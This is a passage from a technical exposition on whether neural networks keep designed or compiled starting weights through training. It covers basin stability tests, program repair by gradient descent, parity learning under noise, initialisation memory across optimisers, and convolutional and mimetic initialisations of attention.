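The Hessian also grows quickly with the number of parameters. It has 11,881 entries for the 109 parameters of the six-neuron name network, and a trillion for a million parameters. Software can estimate the most extreme curvatures without computing the whole matrix, but a more direct test is to disturb the weights, resume training and see where they end up.

The designer copies the construction, adds a little random noise to every weight, and trains the copy with the method planned for the real run. The designer then measures how far the weights have moved and checks whether the loss and the mechanism have changed. Repeating the test with increasing noise gives a rough estimate of the basin's width. The two-neuron name network recovered from noise of about 10% in such a test. Training one copy without noise also helps. If that copy moves just as far, the loss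 already sloped at the starting weights, and the noise did not cause the movement.

The retraining has to last long enough to reveal an instability. If the loss has a curvature of −0.1 along the displacement and the learning rate is 0.01, each step multiplies the displacement by 1.001. A displacement of 0.001 will still be less than 0.003 after 1,000 steps, so the construction will look stable. The displacement reaches 1 only after about 6,900 steps.

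### Two ways of counting letters

The same network can have stable solutions that implement different procedures. *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model* (Cui, Behrens and colleagues, 2024) showed this with a small transformer that counts letters. The input is a string of 15 letters from an alphabet of 15, and for each position the network has to output how often that position's letter occurs in the whole string. For the shorter string "A B B C A B", the correct output is 2, 3, 3, 1, 2, 3. The transformer has one attention layer followed by one hidden layer of neurons.

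In the semantic solution, each letter attends more strongly to copies of itself, so the attention layer does part of the counting. In the positional solution, the attention weights hardly depend on the letters. Each position mostly keeps its own letter and adds an even mix of the others, and the hidden layer computes the count from the result.

To reach these solutions, Cui and colleagues set some starting weights to zero and froze them, so that the attention weights could depend only on letters in one network and only on positions in the other. They trained the remaining weights from ordinary random values on 35,000 strings, using Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. Both networks scored over 99.8% on new strings.

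Then they unfroze all the weights, added noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to them, and trained for another 100 epochs (passes through the data). Over ten runs, the weights of the positional networks moved an average distance of 0.61 in this second round, compared with 159 in the first. Those of the semantic networks moved 0.46, compared with 164. The loss fell and the accuracy rose slightly, but both types of network kept their own kind of attention pattern and way of counting.

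This is good evidence that both solutions are stable against disturbances of 0.001, but disturbances that small can't show that the basins are wide. The second round also used plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam, so the test does not show that the networks would have stayed at these solutions under Adam. The loss was still falling, so the networks were close to their minima but not quite at them, as Cui and colleagues acknowledge.

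This result is encouraging for a designer. The zeros only limited what the attention layer could use, without building a counting procedure into the network. Once the network had learned the solution, the designer could remove the restriction and the network would keep the solution.

### Which of two stable solutions has the lower loss

One stable solution can be better than another, and which one is better can depend on the amount of data. Cui and colleagues analysed this in a simpler model, a single attention layer with very few free weights. Its inputs are "sentences" of two random vectors, each with $d$ entries. The correct output is a blend of two rules for mixing the vectors, one that depends on their content and one that depends only on their order. The network is trained to reproduce this blend from $n$ examples.

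They let $n$ and $d$ grow together and calculated the training loss as a function of the ratio $\alpha = n/d$. They found two minima. In the positional minimum, the learned weights line up with the markers for first and second place and have nothing in common with the content rule. In the semantic minimum, the weights line up with the content rule and have nothing in common with the markers. For a wide range of blends, the positional minimum has the lower training loss when $\alpha$ is below a threshold $\alpha_c$, and the semantic minimum has the lower loss above it. The threshold is higher when the correct output depends more on position.

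The calculation is not fully proven because it assumes that a certain iterative algorithm converges, which Cui and colleagues believe but did not prove. They also cannot rule out a third, even lower minimum. Simulations with $d = 1{,}000$ agreed well with the predictions.

The solution with the lower loss can still be hard to find. In the simulations, gradient descent reached the semantic minimum when it started at the correct content weights, which a designer would have to know already. From random starts, it sometimes reached one minimum, sometimes the other, and sometimes got stuck elsewhere. A designer who starts at the semantic solution with too few examples may therefore end up with a higher training loss than the other minimum would give. In the example that Cui and colleagues plot, the test error drops noticeably once there is enough data for the semantic solution to have the lower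 training loss.

### A solution that depended on its labels

The network with 50 neurons and 100 ReLU functions, which beat the naive network only on mixed labels, gave the opposite result. The mixture might still have been just a training aid that helped gradient descent find a way of sharing neurons that would also work without it. In that case, the shared solution would be a stable end point for the clean task, but hard to reach.

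The mixture comes from how the original network represents its input. Each of the 100 inputs has its own random direction in a 1,000-dimensional space. A residual connection adds the input to the neurons' output, and the network reads out the sum along the same 100 directions. The target for each input is $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. If the directions were exactly perpendicular, the residual connection would supply $x$ and the neurons would only have to supply $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$.

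Random directions are only nearly perpendicular. In 1,000 dimensions, two of them typically overlap by about 0.03, so the reading for each input contains a little of the other 99. If the columns of the matrix $W_E$ are the directions, the residual connection supplies $W_E^{\top} W_E\, x$ where it should supply $x$. The neurons have to make up the difference, so what they are really learning is

$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx, \qquad M = I - W_E^{\top} W_E$

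Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves $x$ unchanged, and $M$ is the mixing matrix. For clean labels, $M$ is zero.

*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* tested whether a network trained on mixed labels would keep its solution when training continued on clean ones. The naive network ignores half of the inputs, and each ignored input adds $\tfrac{1}{2}\int_0^1 x^2\,dx = 1/6$ to the loss on average, so its loss on clean labels is 0.0833 per input. The network trained on mixed labels lost its advantage over this baseline as soon as the labels changed, and further training did not restore it.

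The loss on the clean task was already high at the moment of the switch, so the weights had never been a good solution to that task, and training could not reach a better one from there. This is a more basic failure than instability, because a solution on a saddle point would have started with a low loss on the clean task and then drifted away.

When the inputs are sparse and the labels clean, no way of sharing neurons could have achieved a noticeably lower squared error than the naive network. All of the network's output passes through 50 neurons, so it always lies in a 50-dimensional part of the 100-dimensional output space, whatever the neurons compute. Everything in the labels outside that part counts as error. In this setting the labels spread almost evenly over all 100 dimensions, so any network with 50 neurons misses about half of them.

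Mixing makes the labels uneven. Some directions are special to $M$, in that it only stretches or shrinks them by a factor $\lambda$. Along such a direction, the average squared size of the labels is proportional to

$\dfrac{1}{6} + \dfrac{\lambda}{3} + \dfrac{\lambda^2}{3}$

This is more than 1/6 when $\lambda$ is positive and less than 1/6 when $\lambda$ is between −1 and 0. About half the directions have a positive $\lambda$, so 50 neurons can cover the large part of the labels and leave the small part uncovered. For the amount of mixing in the original network, the lowest possible loss is a little under 0.06, and the trained network reached about 0.06.

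The measurements in the transplant study fit this account. The neurons' input and output weights lay mostly within the 50 directions with positive $\lambda$. The loss fell steadily as the researchers increased the mixing, at least until the mixing matrix's entries had a standard deviation of about 0.03. They also built a network by hand from $M$ alone, without training, and it beat the naive loss by less than the trained network did. They did not fully work out the trained network's mechanism.

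The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that a loss below some baseline calls for a check of the mechanism. The transplant is an easy way to do this, because it needs only a version of the task on which the supposed procedure should still work, and no theory of what the network is doing. However, the calculation above holds only for squared error, and *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* obtained a shared solution on clean labels by changing the loss.

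### Starting from a program with mistakes in it

Often the designer's construction is imperfect, and training should move the network away from it, but not far. Silva, Thorén and Monperrus (2025), in *Gradient-Based Program Repair*, tested how well this works for compiled programs. They made copies of six RASP programs, for tasks such as sorting, reversing a sequence and checking brackets, and introduced one to five faults into each copy. They then compiled the faulty copies into transformers with Tracr and trained them by gradient descent on examples of the correct behaviour.

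One of the programs counts how often each letter occurs. For each letter, the correct version selects all positions with the same letter. A faulty version also selects positions with letters later in the alphabet, so "a c d b a d" gives 6, 3, 2, 4, 6, 2 instead of 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 2. The collection has 1,466 such programs. Before training, half of them got at most 2% of the test sequences right.

Silva and colleagues counted a program as repaired if at least 99% of its outputs on new sequences were exactly right. For five of the six original programs, training repaired most of the faulty copies. For the sixth, which sorts letters by how common they are, accuracy improved but most copies still made some errors.

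They also varied the number of examples, leaving out one of the six programs because it had too few distinct inputs. This left 1,135 faulty copies. For comparison, they ran a search that systematically tries edits to the program text, up to a limit of 500 programs.

| Number of faults | Repaired by training, 100 examples | Repaired by training, 40,000 examples | Repaired by searching the text |
|---|---|---|---|
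| 1 | 41.2% | 58.0% | 100% |
| 2 | 20.3% | 53.7% | 65.8% |
| 3 | 20.5% | 47.0% | 42.3% |
| 4 | 21.6% | 55.1% | 36.9% |
| 5 | 23.0% | 43.0% | 31.0% |
| All | 25.3% | 52.5% | 60.8% |

The search had an unfair advantage because it used the same kinds of edit that had created the faults. Training still did better on programs with four or five faults, where the number of possible combinations of edits is very large. Repair rates for these programs were lower in the main experiment, which included all six programs, at 45.4% for four faults and 33.6% for five.

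The number of faults in a program has surprisingly little effect on whether gradient descent corrects it. Training failed on 42% of programs with only one fault. A likely reason is that a small change to a program's text can require a large change to the weights. With an alphabet of four letters, replacing "equal" with "equal or later" changes 6 of the 16 entries in the table that specifies which letters attend to which. Tracr's very large attention scores also leave a wrongly excluded position with almost no gradient to correct the error.

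Training cannot change the architecture either. If the correct program needs an attention head that the faulty program did not, the network compiled from the faulty program will lack that head.

Nobody can yet say what most of the repaired networks compute. Silva and colleagues judged them by their outputs, and they say that turning the trained weights back into a readable program is an unsolved problem. A repaired network might run the original program with the fault corrected, or it might have kept the fault and learned to compensate for it in a later layer. The comparison with text search also doesn't show how much the compiled start contributed, because it includes no unsteered runs.

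### How near is near enough

In a few cases, researchers have proved how close the starting weights must be to the chosen procedure. One case is parity, the task of multiplying $d$ inputs that are each +1 or −1. The product is +1 if an even number of inputs are −1, and −1 otherwise. Parity is hard to learn step by step because changing any input reverses the answer, so getting most of the inputs right is no better than guessing.

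Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons in which every starting weight from input to neuron is +1 or −1, chosen at random. Although these weights are random, each neuron's weighted total determines the parity of the inputs, which is +1 if an even number of them are −1 and −1 if an odd number are. Suppose that there are four inputs and that a neuron's four weights are all +1. Its total is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on whether none, one, two, three or four of the inputs are −1. The parity is therefore +1 when the total is 4, 0 or −4, and −1 when it is 2 or −2. If some of the weights are −1, the total still determines the parity, though the two answers may be swapped for every input. The encoder therefore contains the parity before training starts, and the decoder only has to learn to read it.

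Abbe and colleagues proved that, with sufficiently many neurons and a frozen encoder, a single step of gradient descent on the decoder gives perfect accuracy. Their proof requires a number of neurons that grows as $d^4$. They then added random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each weight of ±1.

| Noise $\sigma$ | What training does |
|---|---|
| Up to $C/d$, for some constant $C$ | learns parity (proved for the hinge loss) |
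| Between $C/d$ and a constant $\sigma_0$ | open |
| Above $\sigma_0$ | does no better than guessing, unless the network or the training time is exponentially large (proved for the correlation loss) |

The two proofs use different losses. The hinge loss penalises answers that are wrong or only narrowly right, while the correlation loss rewards outputs with the correct sign, and rewards larger ones more. The negative proof also assumes a small random error in every gradient. It shows that the gradient is almost exactly what it would be if the labels were random, so it gives training almost no information about the correct answers. The same holds for starting weights drawn from a normal distribution, the usual way to initialise a network.

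A rough argument suggests that the true limit on the noise might be about $\sigma = 1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.14 for 50 inputs. Neighbouring totals are 2 apart, and noise in $d$ weights shifts a neuron's total by about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, so the totals start to become hard to tell apart when this shift approaches 1. In experiments with 50 inputs, a deeper network and the hinge loss, Abbe and colleagues saw some learning at noise levels of 0.1 and 0.2, with accuracy declining as the noise grew. With more inputs, the same noise levels prevented learning. These results fit the argument but do not prove it.

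Other starts that look just as orderly failed in the experiments because their codes lose the one quantity that the decoder needs. One start set some of the weights to zero, and a neuron cannot register an input whose weight is zero. Another chose each weight from −2, −1, 1 and 2. Changing an input with a weight of 2 moves the neuron's total by 4, which takes it from one "+1" value to the next, so the total gives the parity of only some of the inputs.

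In the proofs and experiments, the tolerance to disturbance also shrinks as the task grows, so a designer has to repeat the disturbance test at the task size they intend to use.

### A basin with a known boundary

Small random weights are the standard start for transformers, but in one simple case they reliably lead to the wrong procedure. In *Local to Global*, Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers to predict the next symbol in a string of 0s and 1s. Each symbol depends only on the one before it. A 0 is followed by a 1 with probability $p$, and a 1 is followed by a 0 with probability $q$.

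The best procedure, the bigram solution, predicts the next symbol from the current one. A poorer procedure, the unigram solution, ignores the current symbol and always predicts a 1 with probability equal to the overall frequency of 1s. With $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.8$, that frequency is 38%, and the loss is 0.666 for the unigram solution and 0.619 for the bigram solution.

Makkuva and colleagues observed that the trained weights had a very simple structure, which let them describe the network with only two numbers. One of them, $e$, sets the size of the code for each symbol, and the other, $w$, sets the strength of the hidden layer. The current symbol then affects the prediction only through the quantity

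$e^2\,(1 + 2w|w|)$

If this value is positive, the network gives a 1 a higher probability of coming next after a 1 than after a 0. If it is zero, the network's prediction doesn't depend on the current symbol.

When $p + q$ is greater than 1, the symbols tend to alternate, so the correct value is negative. For $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.8$ it is about −1.39. But near the usual start, where $e$ and $w$ are both close to zero, the expression in brackets is close to 1, so the current symbol shifts the prediction in the wrong direction. Shrinking $e$ is the fastest way to correct this, so training takes $e$ to zero and ends at the unigram solution. Every small change in $e$ from there increases the loss, so this end point is stable, although it is not the intended one. When $p + q$ is less than 1, the correct value is positive, and the same small starting weights lead to the bigram solution.

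The two-number model is simple enough to give the exact boundary between the basins. When $p + q$ is greater than 1, every start with $w \ge 0$ leads to the unigram solution. So does every start with $w$ between −0.707 and 0 if the size of $e$ is below

$\sqrt{w^2 - \ln(-w) - 0.847}$

At $w = -0.5$ this limit is 0.31, so a start with $e = 0.2$ ends at the unigram solution and one with $e = 0.4$ ends at the bigram solution. At $w = -0.1$ the limit is 1.21, so a start with $w$ closer to zero needs a much larger $e$ to reach the bigram solution.

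Makkuva and colleagues used the boundary to choose better starting weights for the full transformer. They set every entry of the symbol code to 0.5, every weight into the hidden layer to 1 and every weight out of it to −1, which corresponds to a negative $w$. For $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.8$, training from the standard small random weights ended at the unigram loss, while training from the new weights ended at the bigram loss.

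These results apply to transformers that use the same weights to read in symbols and write out predictions. The exact boundary also assumes infinitely small training steps and an attention layer that contributes nothing. When Makkuva and colleagues added a third parameter for attention, they could still list every point where training can end, but they found no formula for which starting weights lead to which end point.

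## How long training keeps a trace of its start

In the two-number transformer model, the starting weights determined whether training reached the unigram or the bigram solution. Good solutions can also form a continuous family, in which the weights can move from one solution to another without changing the loss. The training examples then don't favor any one member of the family, so the end point depends on the starting weights unless something in the training method removes their influence.

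### Two weights for one job

Suppose a network receives the readings of two thermometers in the same room, which agree in every training example. It outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and has to return the temperature. When both readings are 1, half the squared error is

$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 + w_2 - 1)^2$

Every pair of weights that adds up to 1 fits the training examples perfectly. With (1, 0) the network copies the first thermometer, with (0, 1) it copies the second, and with (0.5, 0.5) it averages them. These procedures would give different outputs if one thermometer broke.

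The gradient is $w_1 + w_2 - 1$ for both weights, so each step of gradient descent moves them by the same amount and their difference $w_1 - w_2$ never changes. Training stops when the weights add up to 1. If they start at (0.9, 0), training moves each weight by only 0.05.

Weight decay of strength $\lambda$ adds $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$ to the loss. This pulls the larger weight down harder than the smaller one, so the difference shrinks:

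$w_1 - w_2 = (\text{starting difference}) \times e^{-\lambda t}$

Here $t$ is the learning rate times the number of steps. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the factor at $t = 300$ is $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05.

| Start | End without weight decay | At $t = 300$ with weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0) | (0.95, 0.05) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| (0, 0.9) | (0.05, 0.95) | (0.48, 0.52) |

Weight decay has slowly removed the influence of the start and replaced the chosen procedure with averaging. The error in the sum falls to 5% of its original size by about $t = 1.5$, while the difference takes 200 times as long to shrink by the same proportion. A designer who inspects the weights as soon as the loss stops falling would find the chosen procedure almost intact, even though further training would remove it.

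The difference between the two weights would remain here even with random batches or Adam. The readings agree in every example, so any batch gives both weights the same gradient. Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, which is also the same for both weights.

### Measuring the dependence on the start

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, measured how far the result of training depends on the size of the random starting weights. If $\bar a(\sigma)$ is the average test accuracy over several random seeds when the starting weights have scale $\sigma$, their measure of initialisation memory is

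$\max_\sigma \bar a(\sigma) - \min_\sigma \bar a(\sigma)$

A value of zero means that the average accuracy is the same at every starting scale they tried.

Das and colleagues trained ResNets, a common type of image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Their main experiment used a nine-layer network with 6.6 million parameters. They combined 25 starting scales from 0.1 to 2.5, where 1 is an ordinary scale, with five batch sizes and five optimisers: plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), SGD with momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next), Adam, AdamW (Adam with weight decay) and Muon (which adjusts the update to each weight matrix as a whole). They used 10 seeds for each combination, which made 6,250 networks. They trained each network for 300 epochs at a low initial learning rate of 0.001 and tested the version with the lowest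 loss on held-out validation pictures.

With plain SGD and batches of 128 pictures, average test accuracy ranged from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, a spread of 26.5 points before rounding. Yet at every scale the network classified at least 99.5% of its training pictures correctly. The spread was 4.3 points for Adam, 4.7 for AdamW and 4.0 for Muon. Adam used no weight decay, so weight decay cannot explain the whole contrast with SGD. Under SGD, networks that started with larger weights also ended with larger weights, while the other three methods brought the weights towards a common size.

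Training for longer at the same low learning rate hardly reduced the spread. After 5,000 epochs, the spread under SGD was still about 26 points with batches of 128, and 21.9 with batches of 16. These longer runs used one seed each.

SGD lost the dependence when Das and colleagues changed its settings. A learning rate of 0.01 with a weight penalty of 0.01 reduced the spread to 0.3 points. With batches of 128, a standard tuned recipe (a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay, and randomly shifted and flipped pictures) gave 94.2% accuracy from both the smallest and the largest scale, the only two tested with it. With batches of 16, some runs of the same recipe nearly diverged early on and never fully recovered.

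### Three clocks

Das and colleagues explain these results with a conserved quantity, much like $w_1 - w_2$ above. Take the earlier network with weights $u$ and $v$, whose product should be 1. Writing $g = uv - 1$ for its error on an input of 1, a step of gradient descent changes $u$ to $u - \eta g v$ and $v$ to $v - \eta g u$. Squaring and subtracting gives

$u_{\text{new}}^2 - v_{\text{new}}^2 = (1 - \eta^2 g^2)(u^2 - v^2)$

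The terms in $\eta$ cancel, leaving only a term in $\eta^2$, so the imbalance $u^2 - v^2$ hardly changes when the steps are very small. It stops changing once the network makes no errors and $g$ is zero.

Random batches can keep it changing. If the examples disagree slightly, a batch usually still has a gradient at weights that are best on average. The typical size of $g^2$ from this noise is inversely proportional to the batch size $b$, so its effect on the imbalance builds up as $\eta^2/b$ per step. Weight decay shrinks the imbalance directly, at a rate proportional to $\lambda\eta$. Adam in effect gives $u$ and $v$ different learning rates. The terms in $\eta$ then no longer cancel, and each step can change the imbalance by an amount proportional to $\eta$. Adding up over all steps gives three clocks:

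$T_{\text{SGD}} = \dfrac{1}{b}\sum_k \eta_k^2 \qquad T_{L_2} = \lambda \sum_k \eta_k \qquad T_{\text{adapt}} = \sum_k \eta_k$

The low learning rate slows SGD disproportionately, because SGD's timescale depends on the square of the learning rate. The table's values for the runs without weight decay come from the SGD formula. They ignore the gradual lowering of the learning rate, which all but the 5,000-epoch runs used.

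| Batch size | Learning rate | Epochs | SGD clock | Accuracy spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.0007 | 26.5 |
| 128 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.012 | about 26 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.047 | 22.8 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 300 | 0.073 | 23.8 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.78 | 21.9 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 300 | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| 128 | 0.1 | 300 | 7.3 | 8.1 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 300 | 470 | 4.5 |

The spread falls as the clock advances, with one small exception, and most of the fall comes after the clock passes 1. On this clock, slow SGD with batches of 128 would need about 1.9 million epochs to reach 4.7.

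The weight-decay clock also passes a stricter test, in which the learning rate changes but the reading stays the same. With batches of 128, a learning rate of 0.01 with a penalty of 0.001 gives a reading of 0.94, as does a learning rate of 0.001 with a penalty of 0.01. The spreads were similar, at 17.4 and 18.5 points. Raising the reading to 4.7 reduced the spread to 0.9 points. At the low learning rate, Adam's own clock reads about 94.

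The clocks measure how much a method can change the imbalance, but the imbalance may not vanish. Das and colleagues ran several methods on the two-weight product network, starting from weights (1, 6), where the imbalance is −35. Twenty steps of gradient descent left it near −35 at a learning rate of 0.01 and took it to about −3 at 0.04. SGD on examples with targets of 0, 1 and 2 brought it to about zero. Adam without random batches stalled at about −27 because the gradient vanished once the network fitted its targets exactly, but with random batches it also reached zero. The derivations hold for linear networks. Das and colleagues use them to organise their results on ResNets but do not present them as a theorem about ResNets.

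### What an accuracy spread can miss

Das and colleagues varied the scale of the random starting weights but did not track which algorithm each network learned. Their measure would be zero even if two runs reached the same accuracy by different procedures, as the networks for names and for counting letters can. Averaging over seeds also hides differences between individual starts of the same scale.

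The scale of the starting weights also affects how fast a network learns, as well as the function it starts from. The ResNets use batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's values across the batch and so cancels most of the effect of larger incoming weights. Larger weights still change more slowly in proportion to their size, as with the rescaled ReLU neurons earlier, so part of the spread may come from differences in learning speed. In a 56-layer ResNet, the spread under slow SGD was 24.2 points, but this was mainly because the network failed to train at the largest scale, where it classified only 61% of its training pictures correctly.

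Training can erase one trace of the starting weights and leave another. With a little weight decay and small steps, the product network goes from (1, 6) to nearly (1, 1), and from (−1, −6) to nearly (−1, −1). In both cases it loses its imbalance but keeps the signs of its weights. However long training lasts, it never crosses from one solution to the other, because each step multiplies $u + v$ by a positive number. Both trained networks nevertheless return their input almost unchanged. Separate stable solutions, such as the positional and semantic ways of counting letters, could likewise survive settings that remove any dependence on scale.

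### The optimiser helps choose the solution

Two optimisers can also reach different solutions from the same starting weights. Suppose the second thermometer always shows twice the correct value, so that perfect weights satisfy $w_1 + 2w_2 = 1$. The gradient for $w_2$ is then twice the gradient for $w_1$. From (0, 0), gradient descent moves $w_2$ twice as far as $w_1$ and ends at (0.2, 0.4). Adam cancels the factor of two and moves both weights equally, ending at about (0.33, 0.33). Both solutions fit the training data perfectly, but Adam's gives the first thermometer more influence.

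Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025) that designers should choose an optimiser partly for the kind of solution it favours. In one of their examples, a network with a single hidden layer learned three handwritten-digit recognition tasks in sequence, each with the pixels shuffled differently. They compared SGD and AdamW with Shampoo, an optimiser that takes some account of how changing one weight affects the gradients of others. Starting from the same weights, the network trained with Shampoo used fewer independent directions for its hidden values. It also performed better across the three tasks because it forgot less of the earlier ones.

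This shows that the networks store information differently, but not that they use different algorithms. Because of this difference, a steered run and its unsteered comparison should use the same optimiser. Otherwise, a difference between the trained networks might come from the optimiser rather than the starting weights.

### Copying a small network into a larger one

A 2026 experiment tested whether a larger network would keep something more specific than a scale. The researcher trained a small transformer to judge positions and choose moves in Domineering, a board game in which one player places vertical dominoes and the other horizontal ones until someone cannot move. The board was 16 by 16. The transformer also had to learn the number of legal vertical moves minus the number of legal horizontal ones in each of 16 sectors of the board.

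The researcher then copied this network into the first three layers of a larger transformer. The extra attention heads and neurons in those layers received random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights. They therefore contributed nothing at the start of training, and the three layers computed exactly what the small network had computed.

The new parts can still learn after such a function-preserving embedding. The gradient for a neuron's outgoing weight is the neuron's value times an error signal. This gradient is usually not zero, because the random incoming weights give the neuron a nonzero value. After one step the outgoing weight is no longer zero, so gradients can also reach the incoming weights.

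The larger network trained only on the game. The researcher then fitted a linear formula to predict the sector quantities from the network's internal values at the third layer. On average over three seeds, the formula explained about 33% of the variance, compared with 28% in large networks that had started from random weights. Large networks that inherited a small network trained without the sector task scored lower than the random starts. The gain therefore came from what the small network had learned about the sectors.

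The trace was weak, though, and the gap was still shrinking when training stopped. One curve fitted to the decline predicted that the gap would disappear, while another predicted that it would level off, and there was not enough data to tell which was right. The formula also shows only that the information was present. The large network may not have used it, and testing that would require changing the network's internal values. The embedded networks did learn the game faster, but they also benefited from the small network's training.

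### Networks that start as convolutions

Earlier work on images tracked a much larger inherited structure during training. A convolutional layer slides one small filter across a picture, so each output depends only on nearby pixels and every position uses the same weights. A fully connected layer, in which every output has its own weight for every pixel, can do the same job if its weights repeat the filter at each position and are zero elsewhere. For a 4-by-4 picture and a 3-by-3 filter, the fully connected layer has 64 weights, of which 36 are four copies of the filter's nine weights and 28 are zero.

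d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2019), in *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions*, trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and rewrote it in this form at various points during training. They then trained all the weights for another 100 epochs. To see how far the network moved from its start, they divided the overall size of the weights that had been zero by that of all the weights:

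$\delta = \dfrac{\lVert w_{\text{non-local}} \rVert}{\lVert w \rVert}$

This ratio began at zero and never exceeded 8%, compared with about 97% in a fully connected network with an ordinary start. Rewriting the network earlier in training let it move further.

The start also affected accuracy. Even a convolutional network rewritten before any training led to about 62.5% accuracy on new pictures, against 57.5% from an ordinary start. Rewriting after about 20 epochs gave the best accuracy, slightly above that of the convolutional network itself. The small new weights were useless on their own, but together with the filters they could improve accuracy considerably, and many had formed silhouettes of objects in the training pictures. A ratio below 8% is good evidence that the convolutional part survived, but the network had also learned another procedure.

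d'Ascoli and colleagues used settings that favoured a lasting trace. They trained with SGD without momentum or weight decay, at a learning rate of 0.01 and with batches of 250. Over the 100 epochs, the SGD clock reached only 0.008. The clock cannot fully explain their results, however, because the accuracy results were similar when they used Adam.

Attention layers can start as convolutions too. In a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches, nine attention heads can imitate a 3-by-3 filter if each looks at a different neighbouring position. *ConViT* (d'Ascoli, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) gave each head a gate between 0 and 1, starting at 0.73, that sets how much its attention depends on position rather than content. Without the gates, the convolutional start helped early in training but lowered the final accuracy, because attention to position was so strong that content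 had little effect.

The researchers trained the network for 300 epochs on ImageNet, a large set of pictures in 1,000 classes, and measured the average distance between a patch and the patches it attends to. If a patch gives half its attention to itself and half to a patch four places away, the distance is 2. The distance grew in all ten layers with a convolutional start but stayed below that of an ordinary vision transformer. The average gate fell in every layer and reached about zero in layers 6 to 10, while some heads in layers 1 to 5 still relied on position. The ordinary transformer had no gates, so the shorter distances may not come from the starting weights alone.

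In networks with the same architecture, the convolutional start raised accuracy from 81.4% to 82.2% when they were trained on all the data, and from 56.9% to 59.7% when they were trained on a tenth of it. As with KBANN's rules, the start helped more when examples were scarce.

d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2021), in *Transformed CNNs*, went a step further and loaded filters that had already been trained. They rewrote the last few convolutional layers of a network as gated attention and trained it for 50 epochs with AdamW. In the network they examined most closely, the first of the four rewritten layers stayed strongly convolutional, while most heads in the other three switched to content. Accuracy dropped during the first five epochs, as the learning rate rose, and then recovered. A lower learning rate made the drop smaller but the recovery slower, which suggests that the network had to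 lose part of its old solution to find a better one.

How much of the start survived depended partly on the learning rate that d'Ascoli and colleagues chose for the gates. They wanted the layers to be able to stop acting as convolutions, so they set this rate to 0.1, a thousand times the highest rate for the other weights.

### Good training settings and a lasting start

The settings that best preserve a trace of the start are often poor for learning. In the ResNet experiments, the standard recipe had the highest accuracy and removed the dependence on starting scale. Das and colleagues conclude that the same mechanisms improve generalisation and erase the start. Designers who want a network to keep a chosen procedure may therefore have to use lower learning rates, larger batches or less weight decay than they otherwise would.

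Preserving the start lowers accuracy more when the start is worse. From the smallest scale, which was the best start, slow SGD with batches of 128 preserved the start and reached 85.0%. A higher learning rate with a weight penalty of 0.005 erased it and reached 89.1%. From the largest scale, the same change raised accuracy from 58.6% to 88.2%. The convolutional networks also did best when they kept useful structure but were free to change it, which is awkward for a designer who needs the original procedure to remain exactly as written.

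The designer could ease the conflict by giving the weights that hold the procedure a low learning rate and the rest a normal one, the opposite of the approach used for the gates. This slows changes to the procedure, but the other weights can still learn to bypass it.

Another option is to change the target of weight decay. Ordinary decay pulls weights towards zero, but the penalty that Towell and Shavlik described pulls them towards their starting values. In the thermometer network, a simple squared version of this penalty leaves the difference at 0.9 however long training lasts. The same pull would resist corrections to a faulty procedure. The penalty may also lack ordinary decay's benefits for generalisation, since Das and colleagues tested only penalties that pull towards zero.

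## Starting points that specify only part of a procedure

To compile a program into weights or derive weights by hand, a designer must first work out the whole procedure. Often the designer knows only part of it, such as that each part of a picture should attend mostly to its surroundings, or that a layer should be able to reach far back in a sequence. The designer can encode that part in the starting weights and leave the rest to training.

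### Copying a pattern from trained networks

Each attention layer of a vision transformer has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, determine which patches of the picture attend to which, while the value and projection matrices, $W_V$ and $W_{proj}$, determine what information passes between them. Trockman and Kolter (2023), in *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers*, examined these matrices in a network already trained on ImageNet. The product $W_QW_K^\top$ often had clearly positive numbers along its diagonal, and $W_VW_{proj}$ tended to have negative ones. Mimetic initialisation writes this pattern into an untrained network:

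$W_QW_K^\top \approx \alpha_1 Z_1 + \beta_1 I \qquad W_VW_{proj} \approx \alpha_2 Z_2 - \beta_2 I$

$I$ is the identity matrix, and $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are random matrices whose entries have variance $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of entries in the vector that represents each patch. Trockman and Kolter set $\alpha_1$ and $\beta_1$ to 0.7 and $\alpha_2$ and $\beta_2$ to 0.4, then split each right-hand side into two factors to get the four matrices. A random matrix of this kind roughly preserves a vector's length, so when $\alpha = \beta$, the random part of each product has about as much effect as the designed part.

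When the query-key product is close to the identity, the attention score of two patches is roughly the dot product of their vectors. Each vector is the sum of the patch's content and a code for its position. If $P$ is the matrix of position codes and $k$ is the number of dimensions per attention head, the average scores are roughly

$\dfrac{\beta_1}{\sqrt{k}}\left(dI + PP^\top\right)$

The first term raises each patch's score with itself. The second compares positions. The codes consist of sines and cosines at several frequencies $\omega$, and

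$\sin(\omega p)\sin(\omega q) + \cos(\omega p)\cos(\omega q) = \cos(\omega(p-q))$

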